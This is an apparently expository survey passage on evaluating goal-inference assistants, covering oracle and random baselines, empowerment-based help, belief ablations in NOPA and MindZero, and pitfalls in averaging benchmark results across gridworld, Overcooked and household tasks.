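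The oracle does better with two smaller proposals. The first place on the right branch is 3 steps away, and the person has a 69% chance of accepting it. The end of the branch is another 3 steps away, and the person has a 96% chance of accepting that. This plan fits the published figures, in which the oracle's proposals average 3 steps and the simulated person accepts 70% of its first proposals. The oracle fails if it gets fewer than two acceptances in five attempts, which by this arithmetic should happen about once in a hundred episodes. Zhu and colleagues found that it succeeded in 99.0% of 200 episodes. The high success rate depends on the spare attempts, since with only two proposals the same plan would work about two times in three.

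In a second task, with two proposals and only two possible goals, the oracle succeeds 99.5% of the time. The person can judge the right goal easily enough, and the oracle can propose it directly.

Zhu and colleagues tell this oracle the hidden goal and also the true values of ρ and κ, which their ordinary planner has to infer from the person's responses. That planner succeeds in 51.5% of episodes in the corridor task, 47.5 percentage points below the oracle. The gap therefore combines uncertainty about what the person wants with uncertainty about what they are able to judge. By a rough calculation, an assistant that knew the goal but kept proposing the end of the branch directly would succeed in only about 70% of episodes, which suggests that the second kind of uncertainty matters a good deal. To separate the two, an evaluator could add an oracle that knows the goal but has to learn ρ and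 κ.

Some of the gap also comes from planning. Both the ordinary planner and the oracle look only two proposals ahead, although an episode has five. Another version of the planner, with the same model of the person but a simpler way of looking ahead, reaches 76.5%, closing more than half of the gap without better information. Zhu and colleagues describe the oracle as a ceiling for a planner that looks two proposals ahead, not for assistance in general.

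### A comparator that cannot see the goal

Theoretical guarantees often use a different reference point, which is easily mistaken for an oracle. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, for example, bound the regret of learning algorithms in which the person and the assistant play many short rounds. Regret is the difference between what the players earned and what they could have earned with a fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. The meaning of the bound depends on which strategy is used for comparison.

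Here the comparator is the best fixed pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant. The person's policy chooses an action for each goal, and the assistant's policy chooses a response to each action. The comparator's assistant never sees the goal, so the person's actions limit how well it can do.

The difference is clearest in a simple game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use in one of their proofs. The assistant has to name the person's goal, and the person's action serves only as a signal, with one fewer signal than there are goals. With two signals and three equally likely goals, an oracle is right in every round. The best pair of policies gets two of the goals right and always misses the third, so it is right in two thirds of rounds. An assistant that always names the same goal is right in one third. On the normalised scale, with that assistant as the control, the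 best pair scores only 50%.

The guarantee is weaker still, because it covers only a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would earn. Over a long run, that comes to about 42% of rounds in this game, a normalised score of 13%. The algorithms may well do better in practice, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. So an assistant can satisfy the bound and still score far below the oracle.

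In another respect the comparator is more demanding than a benchmark, because it includes the best behavior for the person as well as the assistant. In the block-building example, the best pair earns 2 points per episode because the person signals clearly, while the best assistant for a person who ignores being watched earns 1.5. A benchmark designer who used the best pair as the upper reference would mark that assistant down for the simulated person's habits.

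## Controls that help without inferring the goal

An oracle assistant sets the top of the scale. The bottom must be set just as carefully, because an assistant can shorten a task without understanding the person. In the two-door example, handing over a key earned 60% of the possible gain. Benchmark designers use four no-inference controls to detect such cases, and each rules out a different explanation for a good result.

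| Control | What the assistant does | What it means if the tested assistant does better |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | nothing | the help made a difference |
| Random assistant | acts at random | the help did more than mere activity would |
| Random goal | picks a goal at random and works towards it | it mattered which goal the assistant pursued |
| Goal-agnostic help | does things that are useful for many goals | inferring the goal was worth the trouble |

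Leaving out how the person performs alone can hide harm done by the assistant. Du and colleagues ran a second experiment in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A program called a copilot can override the player's controls, but it cannot see the site. One simulated player, which pressed a wrong button 30% of the time, landed 11.6% of its flights alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with a copilot that also received a reward for keeping the spacecraft controllable. Comparing only the two copilots would have shown which was better, but not that the ordinary one was worse than no help.

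Du and colleagues' study with 20 human players has this gap. The players landed 17% of their flights with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other one, but there is no figure for the same players flying alone. A helper can slow real people down. In one of the household tasks that Zhang and colleagues gave to participants, people took an average of 47 steps alone and 58 with an untrained language model inferring their goal.

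### Measuring a person's options

Goal-agnostic help needs some definition of what is useful whatever the goal. Du and colleagues use empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence which future states occur. For a state s, they define it as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a sequence of T actions by the person and S_T is the state after the last of them. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the actions tell us about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing between sequences, so empowerment describes what the person could do, whatever they usually do.

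If every action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone with a heavy block on each of their four sides can only stay put, so their empowerment one step ahead is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the assistant removes one block, they can stay or step out, which gives 1 bit. With all four blocks gone, they have five options, or 2.3 bits. An assistant that maximises this number will free the person without knowing where they want to go.

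An assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment still needs to know what the person is able to do. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person, so opening it adds nothing to the person's empowerment. Two others lead to the same place, so opening both is no better than opening one.

In the gridworld, the assistant assumes that the person can step onto any free neighbouring square. It simulates 1,000 sequences of moves and counts the distinct final states of the person and the blocks. Du and colleagues also test a proxy that takes less computation, which measures how widely the final states are spread instead of counting them.

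### Trapped in a gridworld

The gridworld experiment was the first to compare this kind of help directly with goal inference. The table shows results for a person trapped in a corner or in the centre of the grid. Each cell gives the success rate, the mean number of steps in successful trials, and a recalculated mean that counts every failure as 1,000 steps, the time limit.

| Assistant | Corner | Centre |
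|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100%; 4.10; 4.10 | 100%; 1.91; 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the goal | 100%; 4.35; 4.35 | 100%; 2.57; 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the goal | 92%; 4.51; 84.1 | 55%; 3.30; 451.8 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%; 4.35; 103.9 | 50%; 2.27; 501.1 |
| Empowerment | 100%; 5.24; 5.24 | 100%; 4.80; 4.80 |
| Empowerment proxy | 99%; 8.79; 18.7 | 100%; 6.71; 6.71 |

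With a short, correct list of goals, inference never fails and is faster than empowerment. If we use the normalised score from the previous section, with empowerment as the control, correct inference captures 77% of the steps that knowing the goal could save in the centre, and 78% in the corner. Without such a list it is much less reliable, especially in the centre. (With 100 trials each, the difference between 50% and 55% there could easily be chance.)

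The failures come from the deadlock described earlier, in which a block covers the goal, the person waits beside it, and the assistant learns nothing more. The empowerment assistant doesn't get stuck this way because it holds no belief about the goal. A block next to the person reduces the number of states they can reach, so the assistant moves it. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment when the deadlock occurs would rescue the failed trials.

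The centre is probably worse than the corner because a typical goal is about two squares from the person, as the oracle's mean of 1.91 steps implies. A block that starts next to the person and moves one square outwards also ends up two squares away, so it has a good chance of landing on the goal.

The experiment shows that one simple form of goal inference is fragile, but a stronger version might have avoided many of the failures. A person would keep walking if no block covered their goal, so standing next to a block and waiting is evidence that the goal is underneath it. An assistant with a better model of the person could use that evidence, at least if the true goal was among those it considered possible.

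The comparison also lacks a random assistant. Over 1,000 steps, one would probably succeed nearly every time, because it would eventually push any block off the goal, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence for empowerment in particular. The average of 4.8 steps is better evidence, since a random assistant would be unlikely to free the person and clear the goal that quickly.

### Averages that drop failed episodes

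The mean for successful trials makes inference over every square look faster in the centre than inference over a correct short list. It leaves out the half of the trials that failed, which are the ones where a block landed on the goal, so the two means cover different sets of goals.

Counting failures at the time limit corrects the ranking, but the size of the gap then depends on a limit that the researchers chose. If a failure counts as L steps, the mean for inference over every square in the centre is

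0.5 × 2.27 + 0.5 × L,

which exceeds empowerment's 4.8 as soon as L is above about 7.3. The ranking would therefore survive almost any sensible limit. The figure of 501 steps, on the other hand, tells us little beyond the fact that half the trials failed and the limit was 1,000.

Rare failures also distort this mean. The empowerment proxy fails once in 100 corner trials, and that trial raises its mean from 8.8 steps to 18.7. An evaluator can avoid the problem by plotting the share of trials finished by each step, which needs no penalty for failure. To compare speed alone, the evaluator could give both assistants the same goals and starting positions and average over the trials that both finish.

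### Harder tests and a random assistant

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed the definition of empowerment and made the gridworld harder. They call their measure effective empowerment and define it as

E(πH, πR) = E[ Σ γ^t I(aH_t; s⁺ | s_t) ],

where aH_t is the person's action at step t and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount factor γ controls how far ahead s⁺ tends to lie. The important difference is that they calculate the mutual information from what the person and the assistant actually do, and drop the maximum over everything the person might do.

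Suppose a person stands at a junction with three open exits, and takes two of them equally often but never the third. Du and colleagues' measure counts all three exits and gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Effective empowerment gives 1 bit, because the unused exit adds nothing. If the person took one exit nine times in ten and another the rest of the time, effective empowerment would fall to 0.47 bits. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment therefore gains little by clearing paths the person never takes.

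Myers and colleagues train neural networks to estimate this quantity from experience with the simulated person. They test the resulting assistant in gridworlds with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With 2 blocks, it eventually performs about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learns more slowly. With more blocks, it earns clearly higher rewards than that method, which does worse than an assistant that acts at random. Du and colleagues' separate goal-inference method also fails on all but the easiest version.

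The older method's way of estimating empowerment may be part of the reason. Myers and colleagues describe it as measuring the spread of random walks, as the proxy does, and the proxy was already slower in the original experiment. On a crowded grid, a random walk seldom gets far whatever the assistant does, so good and bad moves would look much alike. An assistant with a consistent but mistaken preference also repeats its errors, unlike a random assistant.

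The other test uses Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a small kitchen. The simulated person is a program trained to imitate human players. The figures are rewards in three kitchen layouts. "Reward inference" is an assistant that tries to learn the person's reward from their behaviour.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
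|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the new method scores about 18 times as high as the older one, but only about a third higher than an assistant that acts at random. Reward inference does much worse than the random assistant there, likely because a purposeful helper in a tight space can block the cook for long periods, while a random one keeps moving. The results don't include a score for the person alone, so we can't tell whether the random assistant helped or just got in the way less than the others.

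Overcooked is also an odd test of whether inference is necessary. The players always prepare dishes, so the goal does not change between episodes, and an assistant that trains with the same simulated cook can learn the cook's routine. In one layout, Myers and colleagues' assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add another, even though a different pot was nearly full. The assistant has no explicit belief about the goal, but it responds to what the cook has just done, so it is not a strict no-inference control.

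In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train coding assistants to write only the predictable part of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. They train on the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and stop.

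On difficult problems, a simulated programmer succeeded nearly three times as often, on average, with this assistant as with one trained by ordinary imitation. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. Ellis and colleagues describe this as help that doesn't try to infer the person's goal, but the language model has to judge which text is predictable from what the programmer has written so far, and that is evidence about the goal. In effect, the assistant writes whatever most of the likely programs have in common. That may be a very good way to help, but an evaluator couldn't use it to measure how well an assistant can do without any inference.

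### Household tasks and random goals

Puig and colleagues report a low speedup from "Empowerment", a control that helps without inferring the person's goal in the simulated apartments of Online Watch-And-Help. At each step, it draws 20 goals uniformly at random, plans how the person would pursue each one, and works on the subgoal that occurs most often in those plans. Puig and colleagues conclude that effective assistance requires inferring the goal during the task.

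This control shares little with Du and colleagues' method except the name. It is given the possible goals, which their method is not, and it does not measure how many states the person can reach. It picks the most common subgoal, even if the person is about to complete it anyway, whereas Puig and colleagues' assistant weighs the time a subgoal would save against the effort of reaching it. Some of the gap between the control and that assistant may therefore come from planning.

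Puig and colleagues also tested a helper that picks one random goal at the start and pursues it to the end. They tried this helper with human players too, but did not try the "Empowerment" helper with them.

Zhang and colleagues tested a helper that pursues a random goal in both of their environments. In the gridworld, its speedup was 0.0%, compared with 24.5% for their best model. In the household, its speedup was −2.2%, compared with 19.1% for their best model there, so tasks took about 2% longer with the random goal. The household test had 16 episodes and they published no margin of error for these figures, so the true effect there could well be zero.

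A random goal in the gridworld is often partly right. The eight objects form 28 possible pairs, of which one is the true pair, 12 share one object with it, and 15 share none. The helper also gives way to the person and avoids blocking their path, so a wrong guess mainly wastes the helper's own time. This may be why the result is close to zero instead of well below it.

Two large language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, also score 0.0% in this gridworld. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models' predictions kept changing, so the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. Yet Gemini-3-Flash correctly answered 68% of two-choice questions about the person's goal in the same kind of gridworld. The random-goal control shows that this partial understanding did not make the model a useful helper.

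### Why the results disagree

The tasks differ in how much their possible goals have in common. A person inside a ring of blocks needs a way out for practically any goal, so the same action helps with nearly all of them. In the apartments, the person can do the whole task alone, and a helper saves time mainly by moving the objects the goal requires.

The household goals overlap little. Of the 315 dishwasher goals, 205 include at least one fork. If all 661 goals were equally likely, putting a fork in the dishwasher would be useful 31% of the time, and no other single placement would do better. If the five types of task were equally likely, the best placement would be a snack item on the coffee table, which would be useful 20% of the time. Fetching an apple, without deciding where it goes, would be useful about a third of the time under either assumption. A designer can do this calculation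 before running any tests, to see whether help that doesn't infer the goal has a real chance.

Zhang and colleagues' gridworld leaves even less room for helping without inferring the goal. The person moves only every other step while carrying an object, so a helper saves a lot of time by bringing the right object and none by bringing any other. Zhang and colleagues did not test empowerment there, but an assistant probably couldn't do anything that would serve most of the 28 pairs.

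The studies also use different measures. Du and colleagues emphasise the success rate, which favours an assistant that never makes an irreversible mistake. The household studies measure speedup, which rises with early, specific help and falls only slightly after a wrong guess. On speed alone, Du and colleagues' results agree with the household ones, since empowerment took nearly twice as many steps in the centre as correct inference did.

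A proof by Myers and colleagues gives a reason to expect this dependence on the task. Under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward for the person. One assumption is that the person is equally likely to want any pattern of rewards over the possible states. This is a reasonable approximation when the goal is a random square, but a poor one in an apartment, where nearly all possible arrangements of the objects are ones nobody would ask for.

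In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that maximising empowerment can give the wrong result when some of the person's options are irrelevant to every goal. Suppose an assistant can give someone one of two control panels. The first has four buttons, one to fetch each of the four things the person might want. The second only switches ten lamps on and off. The first panel offers 4 outcomes, or 2 bits, and the second offers 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment gives the person the second panel.

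An alternative measure, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham, avoids this mistake:

power(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ.

Here C(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and ζ, which is at least 1, sets how much reliable success counts. The four buttons score 2. The lamps achieve none of the goals, so they score minus infinity. This measure requires a list of possible goals but no belief about which one the person has, so it would make a stronger goal-agnostic control for a household benchmark. In simulations of small random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and measures tied to goals agreed on the best state only about half the time.

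Empowerment can also conflict with finishing the task, because reaching a goal often means giving up other options. When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high in Lunar Lander, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which left the spacecraft able to go anywhere but meant it never landed. Myers and colleagues raise the same worry with the example of a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant shouldn't obstruct the family's choice to have a child because it reduces their travel options.

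Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. In the gridworld, an assistant could free one person by pushing a block into another's path. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping a user can reduce a bystander's empowerment, and notes that earlier tests of goal-agnostic help mostly involved one assistant and one simulated person. A benchmark that includes only the user would count such help as a success.

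## Removing parts of the assistant's belief

A no-inference control can show that inferring the goal improves the assistant's help, but not which part of the inference is responsible. The assistant may benefit from knowing which goals are common, from watching where the person walks, or from keeping several possibilities open. Researchers separate these effects with belief ablations, in which they remove or degrade one part of the goal inference and measure how much worse the help becomes.

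| Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Keep only the likeliest goal | Does it help to consider alternatives? |
| Propose goals uniformly at random | How much depends on knowing which goals are likely? |
| Drop the check against the person's actions | How much depends on watching what the person does? |
| Freeze the belief at the prior | Does it matter that the assistant learns during the task? |
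| Supply the correct belief | How much help does imperfect inference cost? |

There are published ablations of this kind for two household assistants. One builds its belief from separate parts that an evaluator can switch off, and the other uses a language model trained to write the belief down.

### How NOPA forms a belief and acts on it

Online Watch-And-Help, the benchmark set in simulated apartments, came with an assistant called NOPA, short for neurally-guided online probabilistic assistance. Puig and colleagues designed it to work in a loop:

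1. A neural network compares the current state of the apartment with its starting state and proposes 20 goals. The same goal can come up more than once, so the 20 proposals act as a rough probability distribution.
2. For each proposal, a planning program predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps.
3. Whenever the person acts, the assistant drops the proposals whose predicted plan does not include that action. If none are left, or if 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 new goals.
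4. The assistant chooses the subgoal with the best expected benefit, takes one step towards it, and looks again at what the person is doing.

The network receives only the first state and the current one. Puig and colleagues trained it on episodes in which the person worked alone. An assistant changes the order of events, so a network that relied on the whole sequence might have failed once the assistant joined in.

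Step 3 discards predictions where Bayes' rule would only make them less likely. In the earlier example of someone walking to A or B, one surprising step lowered the belief in A from 0.85 to 0.54. NOPA would have dropped every prediction that lacked the step. A goal can remain if it appears several times with different plans and one of them fits. But when the network proposes a new batch of predictions, the assistant loses whatever it had learned from the person's movements, except what shows in the state of the apartment.

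The subgoals in step 4 include the final position of each object as well as intermediate states, such as the person holding a plate. They also include each object's starting position, so that the assistant can put back things nobody needs. The value of a subgoal e is

V(e) = w_r · p(e) · max(L_M − L_H, 0) − w_c · L_H − w_m · ΔD,

where p(e) is the fraction of the 20 predictions that include e, L_M and L_H are the steps the person and the helper would need to reach it, and ΔD is how much further the apartment would end up from its starting state. The weights are 1, 1 and 5. (The paper lists the last one as w_d, presumably a slip.)

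Suppose the helper would need 20 steps to put a plate on the kitchen table, and one moved object counts as a difference of 1. If the person is not predicted to reach the plate within 15 steps, the planner assumes they would need 100. The value of moving the plate is then 80p − 25, where p is the fraction of predictions that include the plate. This is 15 if half of the predictions include it and −5 if a quarter do. Standing still is worth 0, so the helper sets off if at least 7 of the 20 predictions include the plate.

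The formula gives higher values to jobs that the person won't reach for a while. If the person would get to a subgoal in 14 steps and the helper could do it in 4, the value is only 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, even with complete certainty.

### Switching off parts of NOPA

Puig and colleagues tested versions of this assistant with parts removed or replaced. They show the speedups in a bar chart and describe the differences in words.

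| Version | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest goal only | a simpler planner pursues the network's top goal, with no check against actions | less help, especially when the network had only 300 training episodes |
| Most common action | NOPA's inference, but the helper takes the first action that most of its plans share | less help |
| Uniform proposals | random goals replace the network's | much worse goal inference |
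| No check against actions | the assistant keeps proposals that the person's actions contradict | significantly less help |
| No tidying up | w_m = 0 | slightly less help and 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment |

The full method gave the highest speedup of any version except the oracle. Its goal predictions were also the most accurate early in the task, as measured by F1 score. This lead looks modest in the averaged curves, which Puig and colleagues attribute to measuring progress through each episode relative to how long the person takes alone. The difference is clearer in the curve for a single episode in which the person sets the kitchen table for three. There, the full method reaches a fairly high F1 score much sooner than the version that doesn't check the person's actions.

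The step-by-step account of this episode suggests why. At step 2 the person is walking towards the dishwasher, and the assistant drops goals that involve apples and salmon, which are close by but not in the dishwasher. Nobody has moved anything yet, so comparing the two states would have given the network very little information. At step 8 the person picks up a fork, which makes setting the table very likely, and the assistant goes to get a plate. Two steps later the person heads for the kitchen table, which settles the location. The number of places to set becomes clear only after that.

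The person's actions affect the assistant's belief through both the check, which uses them directly, and the network, whose input reflects their effects only after objects have moved. Without the check, the assistant still gets some of this evidence, but later, so this ablation probably understates how much NOPA depends on watching the person.

The version with uniform proposals removes more than its name implies, because it loses both the information about which goals are common and everything the network would have inferred from the state of the apartment. If it draws uniformly from all 661 goals, a batch of 20 contains the true goal only about 3% of the time, and checking cannot recover a goal that is not in the batch. To measure how much the prior matters, an evaluator could let both versions consider all 661 goals, with different starting probabilities.

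The comparison in the first row of the table changes the number of goals, the check against actions and the planner all at once. It therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of considering several goals either, although Puig and colleagues use it to argue that doing so leads to better help. A cleaner test would run NOPA as usual, find the most common goal among the surviving proposals, and give the planner 20 copies of it.

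They did not freeze the belief at the prior either. Their "Empowerment" control comes closest because it never learns anything, but it also chooses subgoals differently, so comparing against it doesn't isolate how much learning helped.

### Rewarding goals that explain behaviour

MindZero (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) replaces this machinery with a single language model. At each step, the model reads a description of the scene and the person's actions so far, then lists possible goals with a probability for each. It lists two goals in the gridworld and ten in the household.

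The training uses no goal labels. Instead of comparing the list with the true goal, it rewards the model for goals that would make the person's actions likely. The reward is

R = Σ q_i log(L_i · P_i) − Σ q_i log q_i,

where q_i is the probability the model gives to goal i, L_i is the likelihood of the observed actions if i were the goal, and P_i is how plausible the goal was to begin with. The second sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the list. It is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly, so it works as a bonus for keeping options open.

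Suppose the model lists two goals whose values of L × P are 0.3 and 0.2. Bayes' rule would give them probabilities of 60% and 40%. With the entropy bonus, and using natural logarithms, the reward is −0.69 for this answer and −1.20 for putting all the probability on the first goal. Without the bonus, the reward for the 60/40 answer drops to −1.37 while the other stays at −1.20, so the model would learn to be certain. The bonus therefore makes the correct probabilities the best answer, at least among the goals the model has listed.

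The formula assumes that the goals on the list are all different. A model that listed the first goal twice, at 50% each, would score −0.51, which is higher than the score for the honest answer. Anyone reproducing the method should check whether the code merges duplicates.

In the gridworld, a planning program supplies the likelihoods by calculating how a person with each goal would act, and every goal has the same prior. In the household, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, judges both the likelihood and the plausibility. The plausibility judgment counts against a goal that includes every object in the apartment, which fits whatever the person picks up but is not a plausible chore. The training method, GRPO, collects 32 answers to each prompt and reinforces those that receive higher rewards than the others.

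The model never receives the hidden goals, even in training. It also needs little data, only 20 household episodes (968 steps) and 1,000 gridworld episodes. But it starts with a good deal of knowledge about kitchens from Qwen3-235B, and the prompt lists the possible tasks.

In the household, training raised the speedup of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 2.3% to 19.1%. Qwen3-235B, which judged the small model's answers, reached 12.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked it to propose goals itself. Judging a proposed goal may be easier than coming up with a good one. In the gridworld, two small models that can read images went from 1.4% to 23.0% and from −0.1% to 24.5%.

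None of these tables includes an oracle, so the 19.1% has no upper reference point. The household runs use NOPA's planner to turn the belief into actions, so adding an oracle would only require giving the planner a list with just the true goal.

### What happens when training leaves something out

Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B, leaving out one part of the method each time. The last column gives the model's computation during the test, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

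| Version | Household speedup | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% | 201.2 |
| No check on plausibility | 17.0% | 200.5 |
| One goal instead of several | 10.3% | 132.6 |
| No entropy bonus | 5.2% | 245.1 |
| No training at all | 2.3% | 213.1 |

Listing several goals accounts for about half of the improvement from training. Checking their plausibility accounts for much less, and with only 16 test episodes, the 2.1-point difference could be chance.

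The result without the entropy bonus is harder to explain. Mode collapse, in which the model becomes too sure of a single goal too early, can't be the whole reason, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to it. A model that may list only one goal is always sure of that goal, and it gets no entropy bonus because a list with one entry has zero entropy. It still scored 10.3%, twice as much as the model that could list ten.

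Without the entropy bonus, goals with a probability near zero may not affect the reward, so training would not push the model to make the rest of its list sensible. Those goals could do harm if the helper still takes them into account at some point. Alternatively, the model may have settled on poor answers early in training and stopped exploring. Publishing the lists, or at least the probability given to the true goal, would help to decide between these explanations. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues say that the diversity of the predictions depends on the prior, multiple hypotheses and the entropy bonus together, and the three may well interact.

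All these ablations change the training, so they address a different question from NOPA's. They show that a model trained to give one goal helps less than one trained to give several, but not what would happen if the fully trained model wrote its usual ten goals and the helper acted only on the top one.

### Better answers, worse help

Zhang and colleagues also tested models on two-choice questions about what a person in a household wants or believes. The models' scores were only loosely connected to the speedups.

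| Model | Questions answered correctly | Household speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B with MindZero | 77.8% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with MindZero | 76.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero | 72.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% | 12.3% |

Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions best but helped least. It couldn't write its list of goals in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on lists from another small model, and they think it learned that model's bad guesses along with the format. GPT-5.2 didn't have this problem, yet it also answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B and helped less. The questions come from a different dataset, about a person looking for a single object, and MindZero trained separate models for them, so the two columns needn't match exactly. Still, the question scores would have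 been a poor basis for choosing a household assistant.

Timing is one reason for the gap. In the gridworld, where the person wants to put two objects next to each other, the untrained models' predictions stay poor until near the end of the task, when the person is carrying one object towards the other and almost nothing is left to do.

The stability of a helper's guesses also matters. The zero speedups of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash in the gridworld came from guesses that kept changing. Suppose the right object is four squares to the helper's left and a wrong one is four squares to its right. A helper whose guess switches at every step is right half of the time, but it moves back and forth and reaches neither object. A helper that picks one of the two at random and sticks to it is also right half of the time on average, but it fetches the right object in half of the episodes. Per-step accuracy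 doesn't distinguish the two helpers, so it would be useful to also report how often the top goal changes.

Both models did much better in the household. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues used a particle filter there, which carries a set of hypotheses from one step to the next. This should steady a model whose guesses change a lot between steps. They don't mention one for the gridworld. Adding one there would show how much of the zero comes from the guesses and how much from the lack of memory. But memory alone may not be enough. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), where AI assistants guide a simulated person through everyday tasks, letting the assistant keep hidden notes between turns gave mixed results.

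The zeros are also weak evidence about current systems. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash without extended reasoning, because the helper had to respond in real time, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on this test. Extended reasoning might not have helped GPT-5.2, which scored 50.7% on the gridworld questions with or without it, about chance level. But Gemini-3-Pro scored 83.7% on the same questions, against 68.0% for Gemini-3-Flash, so a stronger model might have given steadier guesses.

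### Two ways of acting on the same belief

An assistant with a good belief about the person's goal must still decide how to act on it. In the NOPA tests, the helper that took the most common first action used the same inference method as the full version but gave less help. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*.

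The main test is a gridworld with locked doors and coloured keys, where the person wants one of four gems. The assistant watches the person take some steps and then hears an instruction that may be ambiguous, such as a request for a red key when there are three red keys. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible goal is, given the steps and the instruction, and these probabilities are its belief. Other tests used household tasks with 6 to 12 possible goals.

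They compared two rules for acting on this belief. The first, the averaging rule described earlier, here chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The second draws one goal at random, weighted by the belief's probabilities, and follows the best plan for it.

The two rules disagree most when an action helps with one goal but prevents another. In one of the problems, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two red doors. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, which is the more likely goal. Door 3 leads to both the blue gem and the green one. Each key works only once, so opening door 2 makes the green gem unreachable.

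Suppose the blue gem has a 0.66 probability of being the goal and takes 8 steps to reach through door 2 or 10 through door 3. The green gem takes 10 steps through door 3, and we count failing to reach it as 50 steps. The expected number of steps is 0.66 × 8 + 0.34 × 50 = 22.3 for door 2 and 10 for door 3. Under the first rule, the assistant always opens door 3. Under the second, it opens door 2 whenever it draws the blue gem, which happened 66% of the time in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test.

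The table gives the average plan length relative to an assistant that uses all the evidence, minimises expected cost, and stops updating its belief after hearing the instruction. Lower is better.

| Evidence | How the assistant acts | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instruction | lowest expected cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Actions and instruction | one sampled goal | 1.09 | 1.22 |
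| Actions and instruction | lowest expected cost, keeps updating | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Actions only | lowest expected cost | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Actions only | one sampled goal | 1.58 | 1.61 |
| Actions only | lowest expected cost, keeps updating | 1.15 | 1.03 |

With the full evidence, following one sampled goal made plans 9% longer in the gridworld and 22% longer in the household. The household person also had to do a third more of the work, measured by the cost of their actions. The belief was unchanged, so the whole loss comes from how the assistant used it.

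Sampling did better in one of the 30 gridworld problems. The person had acted inefficiently, which led the assistant to believe in the wrong goal. Minimising expected cost then produced the wrong action every time, while sampling sometimes picked the right goal. Sampling also gave slightly shorter plans in the gridworld when the assistant ignored the instruction, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Averaging would plausibly lose its advantage when the belief is poor, because it relies on the probabilities being accurate.

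A third approach is to keep the whole belief up to date but act only on the most likely hypothesis. *Too many cooks* (2020), which models several cooks dividing up the work in a kitchen, does this. Such an assistant ignores its uncertainty when it acts, so it would probably open door 2, but it can switch to another hypothesis when the evidence changes. An assistant that discards the alternatives would have to generate them again first. Papers that report an ablation with "only the most likely goal" should specify whether the assistant kept or discarded the alternatives.

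The table also shows that the effect of freezing the assistant's belief depends on how much the assistant already knows. When it had only the person's early actions as evidence, it gave the right gem an average probability of 0.31, barely above the 0.25 it would get by guessing. Updating the belief as the person continued cut the length of the plans from 1.68 to 1.15. When the assistant also had the instruction, the probability was 0.74 before it did anything, and further updating made almost no difference. Freezing the belief at the prior, before any evidence, would be a more severe test.

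In the household setting, updating with the full evidence made plans longer on average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to a single episode in which the assistant and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress.

### When an ablation misleads

An ablation often changes more than the assistant's belief. The version of MindZero that lists one goal used 132.6 trillion operations, against 201.2 trillion for the full method. Zhang and colleagues calculate these figures by multiplying model size by the amount of text processed, so the one-goal version processed about a third less text. Language models can do better simply because they write more before answering, so listing ten goals may help even if the helper uses only one of them. Computation isn't the only factor, since the version without the entropy bonus used the most and did worst. To separate the effect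 of the belief from that of the extra text, an evaluator could have the one-goal model write ten goals and then choose one.

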